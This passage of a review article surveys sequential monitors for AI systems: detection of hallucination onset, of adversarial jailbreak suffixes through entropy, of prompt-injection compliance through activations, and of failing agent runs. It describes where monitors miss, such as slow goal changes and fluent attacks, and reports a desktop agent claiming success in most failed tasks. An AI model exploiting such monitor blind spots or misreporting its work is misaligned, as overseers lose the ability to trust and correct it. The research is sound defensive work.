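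For example, suppose a jump of 0.33 lasts 50 steps and the total starts at zero. After subtracting the allowance of 0.01, μ is 0.32, so the burst adds 16 points on average. The bound guarantees at least a 95% chance of a miss for any threshold above about 29. For a threshold of 25, the bound exceeds 1 and is uninformative, while the inverse Gaussian formula for signals that end gives about a 0.4% chance of an alarm, assuming almost no errors before the change. The bound is therefore very conservative. It also treats the burst as constant in height, whereas a real classifier recovers gradually.

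### Large changes that are harder to detect

A larger jump can be harder to detect because it speeds up the recovery more than it speeds up the CUSUM's alarm. Doubling the jump roughly halves the CUSUM's delay. For jumps of at least 0.10, Minato and colleagues found that the time to the first tree replacement is proportional to the jump to the power −1.77, so doubling the jump cuts this time by a factor of about 3.4.

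If the whole burst shortens at that rate, doubling the jump reduces the burst's evidence (its height times its length) by about 41%. The measured peak of the total fell by about the same amount, from around 33 at a jump of 0.25 to 19 at a jump of 0.50. The close match is partly luck, since the measured peak was flat between jumps of 0.19 and 0.25, where this calculation predicts a fall.

Minato and colleagues replayed the same streams with parts of the adaptation switched off to find out what erases the evidence. Ordinary learning in the existing trees accounted for 98.6% of the reduction in errors. The first tree replacement accounted for only 0.71%, but it greatly reduced the number of changes detected. With a jump of 0.33 and a threshold of 50, the CUSUM detected 49 of 100 changes when no tree could be replaced, 18 when only the first replacement could happen, and none with full adaptation.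 Many totals probably peaked close to the threshold, where a small loss of evidence can prevent an alarm.

In the simulation, every jump of 0.25 or more was detected when the forest's trees had no internal detectors. After the largest jump, however, this simpler forest was about 24 percentage points less accurate than the adaptive forest. On simulated financial data with 1,080 changes, a detector closely related to the CUSUM caught none with the adaptive forest and 913 with the simpler one. A detector that compares recent windows of errors caught 1,063 with the adaptive forest.

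The CUSUM-type detector failed in the opposite way on noisy data, raising too many alarms. On a recorded stream of insect-sensor data with one gradual change, it raised 86 alarms with the adaptive forest and 7 with a single ordinary tree. Minato and colleagues attribute the extra alarms to the forest replacing trees too early, since each new tree makes more errors until it has learned enough.

The experiments do not cover language models, and Minato and colleagues leave neural networks that learn during use for later work. A language model with fixed weights does not learn from each error in this way. An agent that corrects its own mistake also shortens the signal, but how often this happens before an alarm is a separate question.

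### Long dialogues and label-free scores

*The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* uses scripted dialogues with real language models. In each 100-turn dialogue, a simulated user reports events, such as deliveries to a warehouse, and asks questions whose answers a program can calculate exactly. The study ran 30 dialogues with each of three models: GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3 70B and Gemma 3 12B. Question difficulty stayed constant in 12 of each model's dialogues and changed at known turns in the other 18, first at turn 34 or 51.

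The monitor tracks several measures of quality. Measuring accuracy requires the correct answer, which is usually unavailable in real use. Consistency is whether repeated answers agree, coherence is whether successive reasoning steps avoid contradiction, and stability is whether repeated responses resemble each other. The study feeds averages over the last 20 turns into five detectors, including a CUSUM and an exponentially weighted average. Each detector's threshold is the most sensitive one that raises an alarm in at most 5% of the dialogues with constant difficulty.

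This calibration failed when the models worked from the full conversation. Accuracy fell from about 0.6 to 0.1 within 20 turns, even though the questions did not become harder. This drop occurred in the dialogues meant to represent normal behaviour, so in most configurations no accuracy threshold met the false-alarm limit. The other measures detected at most 11% of the planned changes within 33 turns.

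The measures that need no correct answer were also poor signs of the collapse. For GPT-4o-mini, accuracy fell from 0.61 in the first five turns to 0.08 in the last twenty, while stability rose from 0.94 to 0.98 and coherence fell only from 0.54 to 0.47. A model with a wrong count of the warehouse stock can reason coherently from that count and give the same wrong answer each time. Adding up such scores does not help detect the collapse if they stay level or move in the direction the monitor treats as normal.

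The study then replaced the conversation history with a correct summary of the current state. Average accuracy after turn 20 then stayed between 0.65 and 0.71, and accuracy followed the planned changes in difficulty. But a CUSUM of average accuracy detected only 6 of the 18 changed dialogues for Llama and 1 of 18 for Gemma. A rule based on coherence detected 11 for Llama and 16 for Gemma, but of the 12 dialogues without a change, it gave false alarms in 6 for Llama and 3 for Gemma.

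### How the 20-turn averages delay an alarm

Part of the failure comes from the monitor's timing rules. It needs a full 20-turn window and then discards the first 20 averages, so it cannot raise an alarm before turn 40, but the earliest change comes at turn 34.

The averaging also adds delay. Suppose accuracy falls from 0.8 to 0.5, and a CUSUM adds up the shortfall from 0.8, minus an allowance of 0.15 per turn. If it uses single answers, the total grows by an average of 0.15 per turn as soon as accuracy falls. For a false-alarm rate of 5% over 100 turns, the Brownian formula gives a threshold of about 3.4, which the average path reaches after about 22 turns. With 20-turn averages, the shortfall grows by 0.015 per turn and does not exceed the allowance until after turn 10. The average path then crosses the same threshold after about 37 turns, which is past the study's limit of 33.

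Successive averages are also strongly correlated (0.95 if the answers are independent). Like any window average, this one leaves the long-run noise in the CUSUM unchanged. Averaging adds no new evidence, but it removes short swings, which permits a somewhat lower threshold.

Treating the averages as independent scores would cause many false alarms. Their standard deviation is only 0.09, compared with 0.4 for single answers, so the Brownian formula would give a threshold of about 0.25 instead of 3.4. The study avoids this mistake by calibrating on complete dialogues, which include the correlation between averages. However, 12 dialogues are too few for a 5% limit. One alarm among them would mean a rate of 8%, so the threshold must be high enough that none of them triggers an alarm. A new dialogue of the same kind could still exceed that threshold with a probability of up to 1 in 13, or 7.7%.

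A later analysis used a CUSUM that removed the averages and compared each value with the first 30 turns. In synthetic streams with a change at turn 31, this CUSUM detected 45% of shifts of 0.3 by turn 33, and nearly all shifts of 0.5. The original monitor detected none because it could not yet raise an alarm. On the dialogues with a correct summary, the new CUSUM of accuracy detected 13 to 15 of the 18 changes per model, while the version based on coherence detected only 5 to 8. When both raised an alarm, the coherence alarm came a median of one turn earlier for GPT-4o-mini, but 27 turns later for Llama and 10 later for Gemma.

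### Evidence in a single dialogue

A 100-turn dialogue contains little evidence about a moderate fall in accuracy. In the study's calculations, the smallest drop from 0.8 that a single 20-turn average can detect with 80% probability is 0.24, given one check at a fixed turn and a 5% false-alarm rate. The minimum rises to 0.38 when the false-alarm limit covers all 67 checks from turn 34 to turn 100. Both figures assume independent answers and would be larger if the answers were positively correlated.

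Simulations of the detectors gave a worse result. With a single dialogue, the detectors reached 80% detection within 33 turns only when accuracy fell by about 0.5, but the planned changes in difficulty lowered it by 0.1 to 0.3. Combining six dialogues at each turn reduced the detectable drop to about 0.2, and combining 18 reduced it to about 0.1.

The study also replayed completed sessions of short maths problems. At the 49th session, it switched from answers generated without the model's earlier replies to answers generated with them, which lowers accuracy. With a false-alarm limit of 5%, the best combination of measure and detector caught 6.7% of these switches, barely better than chance.

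Thresholds did not transfer well between models either. With thresholds set on GPT-4o-mini, the later CUSUM of accuracy raised no alarms in that model's 12 unchanged dialogues but raised alarms in 3 of Llama's 12. *KAISEN* (2026) describes a similar problem in audits of clinical risk models, where a CUSUM monitored 48 streams with artificial changes. The CUSUM missed changes in one patient group, where it raised almost no false alarms, and caught every change in another, where it did raise false alarms. The paper recommends no default threshold and advises calibrating on normal data from the population where the monitor will run.

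## Token streams with a marked onset

Human readers can mark the word where a false statement begins in generated text, which can give the text the agreed onset that Modgil's replayed coding runs lacked. *RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) contains nearly 18,000 responses from six language models, which had to answer questions, summarise news or describe a business using documents supplied in the prompt. Two annotators independently marked every span that contradicted the documents or had no basis in them, and the start of the first marked span is the onset.

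Human marks are less exact than a simulated onset. The two annotators agreed on 91.8% of responses but on only 78.8% of spans. A mark can also come before any evidence of an error. In one example, the source document recommends 3D ultrasound scans between 20 and 32 weeks of pregnancy but gives 24 to 30 weeks as the time for the best pictures. A model's answer recommended a scan "between 20 and 32 weeks of pregnancy for the best pictures", and the annotators marked the whole phrase. Its first seven words agree with the source, so a monitor reading left to right can't detect the mistake until later words appear.

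### Delays at matched false-alarm rates

Itkin's preprint on hallucination onset uses the test part of this corpus, which has 2,700 texts, 943 of them with at least one hallucinated span. The tokens are whole words, each with 33 features. *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (Itkin, 2026), a companion preprint, describes the features. Twenty are text statistics, such as whether the word occurs in the source and how many recent words are missing from it. Seven come from a model that estimates whether the source supports or contradicts the sentence, and six measure how predictable the word is to a small language model.

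Itkin compared several ways of turning these features into an alarm. Logistic regression gives each token a linear score, and boosted decision trees give it a nonlinear one. Both raise an alarm when a single token's score passes a threshold. A recurrent network reads the tokens in order and carries information forward. Its output can trigger an alarm directly or feed a CUSUM. Itkin also trained a copy of the network on shuffled tokens to measure how much token order matters.

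All thresholds give the same ARL on the hallucination-free texts, which Itkin joined into one long stream. The table shows the mean delay in tokens for the onsets each detector caught, with recall in brackets.

| Detector | ARL 50 | ARL 100 | ARL 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear score, single token | 30.7 (35%) | 30.8 (31%) | 35.9 (20%) |
| Boosted trees, single token | 14.4 (38%) | 17.9 (40%) | 21.4 (33%) |
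| Recurrent network, single output | 11.2 (26%) | 13.4 (30%) | 14.0 (27%) |
| Recurrent network, CUSUM | 9.0 (19%) | 11.5 (24%) | 13.3 (32%) |
| Same, trained on shuffled tokens | 15.3 (17%) | 15.6 (21%) | 15.2 (29%) |
| Lorden's bound | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.5 |

A CUSUM that assumed the features followed a bell curve took about 41 tokens to raise an alarm, longer than even the linear score. Itkin attributes the delay to a poor model of the features, which made the running total accumulate mostly noise.

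Itkin writes that every detector caught under a third of onsets at an ARL of 100, but the boosted trees caught 40%. When each miss is counted as a delay equal to the number of tokens left in the text, the mean delay is 56 to 66 tokens.

Itkin counts a text as a miss if the detector raises an alarm before the onset, so recall depends on early false alarms as well as on how many hallucinations the detector catches. With a false alarm every 100 tokens, early alarms can be common. The recurrent CUSUM's recall rises from 19% to 32% as the false-alarm limit becomes stricter, because a higher threshold loses some slow detections but prevents a larger number of early alarms.

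These recall figures are weak evidence that the detectors respond to hallucinations. Suppose a text has 150 tokens, the onset is equally likely at any of them, and an alarm goes off at random with a 1% chance per token. By Itkin's rules, this alarm would catch about 29% of onsets with a mean delay of 43 tokens, or 56 with misses included. The comparison is rough, because real false alarms tend to cluster in certain texts, but the random alarm's recall and its delay with misses included are both close to those of the trained detectors. The short delay among the onsets the detectors catch is better evidence.

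Delays in live monitoring could be longer than Itkin's figures, because some features may use text that a live monitor would not have yet. The entailment score covers a whole sentence, and a word's relative position depends on the length of the finished text. If the onset study computed these features as the companion preprint describes, the features for the first words of a false sentence already include information from the rest of it.

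Itkin reports mean delays and confidence intervals for the differences between them, but not how delays vary from text to text. A mean of 11.5 tokens could therefore come from fairly consistent delays or from a mix of immediate and very late alarms.

### Delays compared with the length of a hallucination

Most hallucinations are short compared with these delays. In Itkin's data, a hallucinated token is followed by another with probability 0.907, which implies a mean length of 1/(1 − 0.907), or about 11 tokens, roughly the recurrent CUSUM's mean delay. The lengths are skewed, and Itkin gives a median of only 5 tokens, so an alarm 11 tokens after the onset would come after more than half of the hallucinations had ended. It could still prompt a correction of those passages, but it could not stop the model from writing them.

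The signal is therefore temporary, and many spans end before enough evidence has accumulated. After the onset, the recurrent CUSUM rises by an average of 0.82 per token. If scores were independent, an ARL of 100 would need a threshold of about 4.8, but a median span adds only 4.1.

Some late alarms may respond to a later hallucination rather than the first. In the corpus of Niu and colleagues, responses with hallucinations contain almost two hallucinated spans on average. Itkin measures every delay from the first onset, so an alarm triggered by the second span counts as a slow detection of the first.

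The evidence may also be concentrated at the start of a span. Itkin cites Snel and Oh, who used entropy to detect hallucinated tokens in the same corpus. Entropy ranked the first token of a span above a normal token about 80% of the time, but did little better than chance on later tokens in the span. A signal like this suits a single-token rule better than a CUSUM.

### The gap to the theoretical floor

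Itkin estimates the divergence between normal and hallucinated tokens at about 3.5 per token. For an ARL of 100, Lorden's bound on the detection delay is then ln(100)/3.5, or 1.3 tokens, and the recurrent CUSUM takes about nine times as long. Itkin attributes most of this gap to the score. The network's score has ω = 0.95 and μ = 0.82, so usable evidence accumulates at 0.78 per token, and the divergence is 4.5 times that rate. At 0.78 per token, the first-order delay for independent scores is 5.9 tokens.

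Itkin tried several ways to recover the missing evidence, and most had little effect. Reshaping the network's output to match observed frequencies raised the rate by only 12%. Itkin also had a model write five further answers and scored how strongly they contradicted each sentence. These scores added about 0.83 to the estimated divergence, but the retrained network was no faster.

Itkin attributes this to the information lost when 33 features are reduced to one score. Hallucinated tokens differ from normal ones more in the variability of their features than in the averages. The shift in the averages accounts for only 0.40 of the estimated 3.5. A CUSUM that responds to changes in variability and in the correlations between features caught 6.5 percentage points more onsets than the boosted trees, at a similar delay. The gain appeared only on texts from open-weight models.

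The remaining factor of about two, from 5.9 to 11.5 tokens, involves correlation between scores. On normal text, successive scores have a correlation of 0.94, and their long-run variance is about 22 times the ordinary variance. Correcting for this reduces ω to 0.044 and gives a predicted delay of 126 tokens, about ten times the measured delay. According to Itkin, the prediction is too long because the correlation lasts about 22 tokens and the alarms come sooner than that, before the scores have had time to mix.

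This explanation fits the theory of correlated scores, but the tenfold figure compares two different averages. The predicted delay of 126 tokens is an average over all onsets, whereas the measured 11.5 tokens is an average over only the 24% that the CUSUM caught. The predicted delay is also longer than most of the texts allow. Another of Itkin's detectors caught only 2% of onsets and had a mean delay of 80.6 tokens with misses included, so the texts continued for about 80 tokens after the onset on average. If the true mean delay were 126 tokens, many texts would end before the alarm, and the delays for the caught onsets would still be short. The correction is probably too pessimistic for the early alarms, but these data can't show how wrong it is overall.

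The floor is also uncertain. The estimate of 3.5 assumes independent, bell-shaped features, and the CUSUM based on the same assumption was the slowest detector. An estimate that does not assume a bell shape gives 2.8, which raises the floor only to 1.6 tokens. Both estimates treat each token as new evidence, although many of the features average over recent tokens or apply to a whole sentence. Itkin acknowledges that the true floor is probably higher. Separately, no monitor could detect the error in the ultrasound example within 1.3 tokens of the marked onset.

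### The contributions of the score and of accumulation

Itkin concludes that the recurrent CUSUM's advantage comes mostly from a better score and much less from adding scores up. Itkin bases this on a comparison of a series of detectors, each differing from the last in one respect, all at an ARL of 100.

| Change | Mean delay | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear score to boosted trees | 30.8 to 17.9 | 12.9 | 8.8 to 17.0 |
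| Adding a CUSUM to the trees | 17.9 to 13.4 | 4.5 | 1.8 to 7.1 |
| Replacing the trees with the recurrent network | 13.4 to 11.5 | 1.9 | −1.0 to 4.7 |

The nonlinear score accounts for about two-thirds of the total reduction and the CUSUM for less than a quarter. Adding a CUSUM to the linear score also saved about 4.5 tokens. When Itkin retrained the detectors with five random seeds, accumulation saved an average of 3.4 tokens, with a standard deviation of 0.7.

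The boosted trees detect onsets faster than the linear score and catch more of them, which is convincing evidence that a better score helps. The benefit of accumulation is harder to measure because the features of a "single token" already include averages over the last 5, 10 and 20 tokens and running counts of words not in the source. The trees therefore use accumulated evidence even without a CUSUM, and the comparison attributes the benefit of that evidence to the score.

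Differences in recall can instead exaggerate the benefit of a CUSUM. Of the 943 texts with hallucinations, the trees caught the onset in about 377 and the recurrent CUSUM in about 226. If the trees' delays followed an exponential distribution, their fastest 226 alarms would have an average delay of about 7 tokens, less than the CUSUM's 11.5. The CUSUM may therefore seem faster partly because it misses the harder cases. The full distribution of delays would show whether this is true.

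Sequence matters more in the companion preprint, but the task is different. Itkin trained a network to label every token after reading the whole text in both directions. It ranked hallucinated tokens above normal ones 84% of the time, compared with 73% for logistic regression. Itkin attributes 44% of this gain to token order, 24% to combining information across the text and 32% to nonlinear scoring. A live monitor can't use later words to reinterpret earlier ones, so part of this gain is not available for early detection.

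### Entropy and adversarial suffixes

Accumulation made a larger difference in a study of adversarial suffixes, which are texts that an attacker appends to a harmful request to make the model comply. The onset is exact because it is the first token of the suffix. In *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026) tracked the entropy of the model's next-token prediction as it read each prompt. Entropy measures the model's uncertainty, and is low when one token is very likely and high when many are plausible. They found that suffixes often raise the entropy and keep it high, even when the text reads fluently.

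Alshaalan and Rodrigues calculate the baseline from the system prompt, the fixed instructions at the start of every conversation. They take the median entropy of its tokens and estimate the standard deviation from the typical distance between the tokens' entropies and that median, which makes the baseline less sensitive to a few extreme tokens. The monitor expresses the entropy of each token in the user's message relative to this baseline and adds the result to a CUSUM with an allowance of zero.

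An allowance of zero is unusual, because the total then does not tend to fall when normal scores average zero. To avoid false alarms, the monitor relies on users' text having lower average entropy than the baseline, or on prompts ending before the total reaches the threshold.

The tests used 1,012 harmful requests with suffixes from five kinds of attack, and 1,012 harmless prompts from two collections of questions and instructions. Alshaalan and Rodrigues chose harmless prompts whose perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is, matched that of the more fluent attacks, so the average perplexity of a whole prompt was almost useless for telling the two groups apart. They tested six models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and set the thresholds on different prompts from the ones they scored.

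The entropy CUSUM's F1 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct, ranged from 0.77 to 0.85 across models. The best alternative, which looks for the most unpredictable token or short window of tokens, scored between 0.74 and 0.83. The CUSUM's lead ranged from almost nothing on Vicuna-7B to 0.08 on LLaMA-2-7B. On LLaMA-2-7B, the published figures imply that the CUSUM caught about 85% of attacks and raised false alarms on about 22% of harmless prompts.

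If only 4% of prompts were attacks, about six in seven alarms would be false at those rates. Alshaalan and Rodrigues therefore also tested the monitor as a filter that decides which prompts to send to LLaMA Guard, a slower safety classifier. In a stream of 17,297 prompts, 4.2% of them attacks, the filter avoided 42% of calls to one version of the classifier without reducing the classifier's F1 score.

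They compared a CUSUM with a single-token rule on LLaMA-2-7B to separate the effect of accumulation from that of the score. The CUSUM raised F1 from 0.70 to 0.82 for entropy, and from 0.73 to 0.87 for a score that measures how unlikely each token was. With the CUSUM, changing the score changed F1 by only about 0.06. Itkin found the reverse, and the length of the signal may explain much of the difference. Half of the hallucinations in Itkin's study last no more than five tokens, whereas a suffix that keeps entropy high gives the CUSUM's running total more time to grow. Itkin's trained scores also include some accumulation.

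Prompt length could account for some of the CUSUM's advantage. With an allowance of zero, the highest total tends to grow with the number of tokens, and Alshaalan and Rodrigues matched the prompts by perplexity, not length. A negative allowance of −0.5, which adds half a point for every token, improved F1 on all six models, including from 0.77 to 0.85 on Vicuna-7B. This would be expected if prompts with suffixes were longer, but it could also mean that normal entropy is below the baseline.

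The advantage also disappeared when Alshaalan and Rodrigues tested on a kind of attack they had left out when setting the threshold. Mean F1 was between 0.45 and 0.49 for the CUSUM with an allowance of zero, and between 0.47 and 0.51 for the best window rule.

### Where the entropy alarm falls

On LLaMA-2-7B, the entropy CUSUM raised no alarms during the request that precedes the attack suffix. Of the prompts that triggered it, 79.6% were attacks in which every alarm came inside the suffix, and the other 20.4% were harmless prompts. For the window rules, only 17% to 46% of triggered prompts had all their alarms inside the suffix. Part of that difference arises because a window that covers both the request and the suffix counts as starting early.

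The absence of early alarms does not show that the monitor can find the exact onset. The harmful requests may be too short for the total to reach the threshold, since the same monitor raised alarms on many harmless prompts. Even an alarm on the last token of a suffix would count as correctly placed.

Alshaalan and Rodrigues also estimate the onset as the token after the last reset before the alarm. They do not report how far this estimate is from the true onset. With an allowance of zero, the total may go a long time without a reset, so the estimate could be much too early.

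They know the true onset of every attack but report neither the mean nor the distribution of alarm delays. The closest they come is a plot of the running total after the onset, with its median and interquartile range across prompts. The total rises quickly for one kind of attack, and more slowly and less consistently for the more fluent ones. This suggests later and more variable alarms for fluent attacks, but the plot shows the spread of the total at each token, not the spread of alarm times.

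### Re-decoding without marked onsets

Monitors can also trigger a repair while a model is still generating text. *CUSUM-Shaped Inference-Time Monitoring and Targeted Re-Decoding for Quantized Small Language Model Reasoning* (Ettifouri, Belfatmi and colleagues, preprint, July 2026) tested this on a small model that solves mathematics problems step by step. The model was quantised, meaning its weights were stored with fewer bits to save memory, which can make its reasoning worse. After an alarm, the system deletes the most recent text and has the model continue from what remains under different sampling rules.

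An earlier version shows how strongly alarms depend on the allowance. In *Calibrated e-CUSUM Decoding for Quantized Reasoning Models*, Ettifouri, Belfatmi and colleagues (2026) scored each token by its uncertainty and by how much the recent text repeated itself. They compared the score with a normal level that serves as the allowance. With a level of 0.15, the monitor alarmed on about 93% of answers. Raising the level to 0.41, the 90th percentile of scores in successful runs, made alarms selective. About 60% of the answers that triggered an alarm were failures, compared with 38% of all answers.

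That preprint also tested the monitor on artificial token streams, including normal text and confident repetition. The monitor caught every repetitive stream and raised no alarms on the normal ones. A second monitor, based only on token probabilities, caught 42% of the repetitive streams and raised false alarms on 63% of the normal ones. When a model is confidently repeating itself, each token is almost exactly as probable as the model predicts, so this second monitor's score stays near zero. The preprint reports only the share of streams with an alarm, not the delay before each alarm.

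The July re-decoding system scores overlapping 64-token windows, starting a new one every 32 tokens. It ranks each window against windows from the same part of successful runs, converts the rank into evidence, and adds that evidence to a running total with a reset. Ettifouri and colleagues call the total "CUSUM-shaped" because overlapping windows violate the assumptions behind a formal false-alarm guarantee. They set the threshold at 11.4, which 3 of 62 successful development runs exceeded.

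The preprint doesn't report a minimum delay, but these rules imply one. With 99 reference windows, for example, the most extreme possible rank adds about 1.7 to the total. If the total starts at zero, it takes seven such windows in a row to trigger the alarm, so the alarm can't come until about 200 tokens after the onset. More reference windows would allow larger increments and a shorter minimum delay.

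On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the system raised accuracy from 54.7% to 56.4% over three runs per problem. The 95% confidence interval for the gain was 0.5 to 2.8 percentage points. Interventions at random times gave 54.6%. This suggests that timing matters but does not isolate its effect, because the random system intervened in only 9.4% of runs, compared with 22.6% for the monitor.

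The gain did not carry over to Omni-MATH, a harder set, where accuracy was 16.7% without the monitor and 16.6% with it. Recalibration on that set raised the threshold to 47.7, and the system intervened in only 4.6% of runs. In the example with 99 reference windows, the higher threshold would require 29 extreme windows in a row and delay the alarm by at least about 900 tokens. Late alarms could therefore have contributed to the failure. Ettifouri and colleagues suggest that the errors may instead be of a kind the monitor does not detect, but their data can't distinguish between these explanations.

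Their other comparisons provide no evidence that the reset locates the start of the trouble. In one run of MATH-500, going back to a point based on the last reset gave 281 correct answers. Always going back 1,024 tokens gave 284, and removing the reset from the running total gave 281. These differences are too small to favour any version, and final accuracy depends on the quality of the repair as well as the timing of the alarm.

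Ettifouri and colleagues state that without marked onsets they can't estimate the monitor's precision, recall or delay. An alarm followed by a correct answer might have caught an error early, caught it late or interrupted reasoning that was already sound. Their preprint therefore reports neither an average delay nor a distribution of delays. They propose adding artificial or human-marked onsets in later work, which would also let them test the monitor and the repair separately.

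## Agent runs that succeed or fail

An agent run gives a monitor less data than a token stream does. A run may last only ten steps, run lengths vary widely, and often the only label is whether the agent completed its task. In *CURA*'s 361 desktop tasks, the median successful run took 10 steps and the median failed run took 23, and no label marks the step where a failed run went wrong. Researchers disagree about whether accumulating evidence helps in runs this short.

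### Delay and lead time

An experimenter who deliberately causes a failure knows its onset and can measure the delay before the alarm. An experimenter who knows only the final outcome can still measure the lead time, the number of steps between the alarm and the end of the run. Delay and lead time add up to the horizon, the number of steps from onset to the end of the run. Suppose an agent goes wrong at step 12 and the monitor alarms at step 20. The delay is 8 steps, but the lead time is 30 steps if the agent continues to step 50 and only 5 if it stops at step 25. A long lead time means that an alarm could have saved much of the run, even if the monitor reacted slowly.

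Outcome labels also make detection look easier than it is. Any alarm in a failed run counts as a correct detection, even if it came before anything went wrong. Failed runs tend to be longer, so a monitor that alarms at random will flag a larger share of failed runs than of successful ones.

Retries also add to the false alarms. In the conference paper *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) points out that if an agent retries a task ten times and an operator reviews the task once, all ten attempts count towards the same false-alarm budget. If the attempts are independent, a 5% false-alarm rate per attempt becomes a 40.1% chance of at least one false alarm per task.

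Gao tested a monitor that reads a small agent's activations just after a tool returns text containing an attacker's instructions. The agent attempted each case ten times, and the monitor had to predict in which attempts the agent would follow those instructions. The monitor's AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen unsafe attempt scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one, was 0.92, where guessing gives 0.5. But with the threshold set for false alarms in 5% of cases, the monitor caught none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe attempt. The two results can differ this much because AUROC averages over all pairs of safe and unsafe attempts, while a strict threshold depends on the few safe attempts with the highest scores.

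Setting such a threshold also takes more runs than many agent benchmarks supply. A designer needs at least 59 independent normal runs to limit false alarms to 5% of runs with 95% confidence, or at least 29 for a 10% limit. Gao had only 23 in a test on web agents and so set no threshold.

### Failures with a known onset

Dubey tested monitors on 2,823 agent runs from 25 datasets. The agents used either Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash or one of three small open models from the Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 families. Dubey writes in one passage of the preprint that 770 runs used real tools, but in another that all of them did. In many runs, Dubey injected a failure at a recorded step. These failures included loops, series of tool errors, changes of goal and corrupted documents.

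At each step the monitor records the agent's text, the uncertainty of its tokens and details of its action, such as the tool and the time taken. An echo-state network predicts each step's measurements from those of earlier steps. The internal weights of this recurrent network keep their random initial values, so Dubey trains only the output layer, using only healthy runs. The prediction error is the score. Separate CUSUMs add up the errors for text, uncertainty and actions, and the monitor raises an alarm when the largest total crosses the threshold.

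A simpler rival has no memory. It measures how far each step is from the average healthy step, relative to normal variation, and alarms when a single distance is too large. Over 1,002 runs with injected failures, the sequential monitor caught 645 and the memoryless one 429. The gap depended on how many steps remained after the onset:

| Steps left after the onset | Sequential monitor's advantage in detection rate |
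|---|---|
| 3 or fewer | 9 percentage points |
| 4 to 8 | 14 percentage points |
| 9 or more | 40 percentage points |

Theory predicts this pattern. The short-signal calculation gave the monitor in the worked example a 4% chance of catching a five-step signal and a 36% chance of catching a ten-step one. A single-score rule with the same ARL would catch about 5% and 11%, so accumulating evidence improves detection only after the first few steps. In Dubey's data, however, the correlation between the horizon and the sequential monitor's advantage is only 0.25, so much of the variation between runs has other causes.

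The memoryless monitor did better than the sequential monitor on two datasets of short runs, with AUROCs of 0.85 against 0.78 on one and 0.67 against 0.56 on the other. Dubey points out that these datasets also have the fewest healthy runs for calibration, which may have hurt the sequential monitor more.

The comparison also does not isolate the effect of accumulation, because the two monitors differ in the scores they compute as well as in whether they accumulate evidence. The cleanest test would compare the memoryless distance with and without a CUSUM. In Dubey's example runs, the alarm comes one step after each injected onset, so accumulation contributes little. The examples cannot show how typical such delays are, and Dubey's main results are detection rates rather than delays.

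Detection also varied with the kind of failure. Depending on the dataset, the sequential monitor caught 48% to 100% of loops but at most 20% of cases in which a tool returned the wrong document. An agent that reads the wrong document can go on working normally, so its behaviour adds little to the CUSUM.

AFTraj-2K, a benchmark that other researchers built, has 771 failed runs. Of these, 61% end within three steps of the onset, too soon for either monitor to catch any of them. In the 53 runs with nine or more steps left after the onset, the sequential monitor caught 51% of failures and the memoryless one caught 17%. Overall, the sequential monitor caught 37 failures (4.8%) at a false-alarm budget of 5%, which is no better than alarming at random. Roughly 27 of the 37 came from those 53 runs. The sequential monitor's AUROC was 0.75, so its ranking was again reasonable even though it raised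 almost no useful alarms.

### New models and natural failures

A monitor trained on one agent performed close to chance on another. Dubey fitted it to healthy runs of a Qwen model, then applied it to a Llama model with the same tasks, tools and injected failures. It raised alarms in 75% of healthy Llama runs, and its AUROC was 0.53. After Dubey refitted it to healthy Llama runs, the AUROC rose to 0.89, so the failures were detectable.

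Refitting is cheap for this monitor, which trains in under two seconds, but the operator must first collect healthy runs under the new conditions.

Even a change in sampling settings matters. Dubey collected 30 runs without injected failures at a temperature of 0.9, which makes a model's choices more random. Eleven still failed. In seven the agent stopped without finishing, in three it invented a count, and in one it mixed in unsupported material. The monitors caught only one of the three invented counts, and they raised false alarms in 36% of healthy runs even with a baseline collected at the same temperature.

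The AUROC on these natural failures was between 0.31 and 0.42, so failed runs tended to look more normal than successful ones. Run length may be part of the reason, because in seven of the eleven failures the agent gave up early, leaving fewer steps in which a total could grow. The sample is also very small. In a follow-up of 55 runs, Dubey found only two invented results, when the study plan required ten, and drew no conclusion about detecting them.

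Simple checks did better than the monitor where they applied. A rule that looks for a missing final answer caught all seven unfinished runs. On tasks that end with a calculated total, Dubey recomputed the total from the tool results the agent had received. This caught 60% of failures with no false alarms in 63 correct runs, while the monitor caught 54% with 11 false alarms. Adding a check that the agent had made every required tool call raised the share of failures caught to 96%. These checks work only when the task has a known structure, but they don't need accumulated evidence or a baseline.

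An early alarm is useful only if someone can act on it. In 25 live runs with injected failures, retrying after an alarm fixed four of the five changes of goal and none of the other failures. When a tool was broken, the retry returned the same broken result. The alarm could still save time. A rule against loops ended runs at step 10 that would otherwise have continued to step 30.

### Dubey's simulated runs

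Dubey also compared 11 monitors on simulated runs, in which a program generates the measurements without a language model. The simulation provides exact onsets and long horizons, but Dubey designed the failure patterns in advance and draws no conclusions about real use from the results. Over five repetitions, the echo-state monitor caught 71% of failures and raised false alarms in 4.4% of healthy runs. Its mean lead time was 4.6 steps.

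In the simulation, Dubey gave a fully trained recurrent network the same separate CUSUMs, and it outperformed the echo-state network. Most of the monitor's advantage therefore came from accumulating each kind of measurement separately and using the largest total. Averaging all the measurements first would dilute a change in token uncertainty, which accounts for only 4 of at least 43 numbers per step.

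Accumulating evidence did not help detect slow changes of goal. Every monitor that scores steps by how surprising they are missed them. The network predicts each step from recent ones, so if the goal changes slowly enough, every step resembles the ones before it and the prediction errors stay below the CUSUM's allowance. A baseline that updates itself has much the same effect.

Dubey also simulated using the alarm to decide when to call a more expensive language-model judge. Compared with judging every step, this made 8% of the calls and kept 83% of the detections. The simulated judge caught 90% of failures and wrongly flagged 2% of healthy runs. A real judge that Dubey tested caught 55% and wrongly flagged 5%, and with those figures the combined system kept only 43% of the detections.

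### Failures known only by their outcome

*CURA* monitors an agent that operates a desktop computer through screenshots, mouse and keyboard. The tasks come from OSWorld, a benchmark that scores the final state of the computer. The agent solved 290 of 361 tasks with a limit of 100 steps per run. It claimed success in 64 of the 71 failures, so its own reports were little help in detecting them.

The monitor combines six signals at each step:

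- how often the agent's recent reasoning contains phrases such as "not working" or "going in circles"
- how unusual the step's duration, output length, reasoning length and screen change are for that type of action
- how far the next screen differs from a prediction
- how many tokens the agent writes
- how widely its visits are spread over different screens
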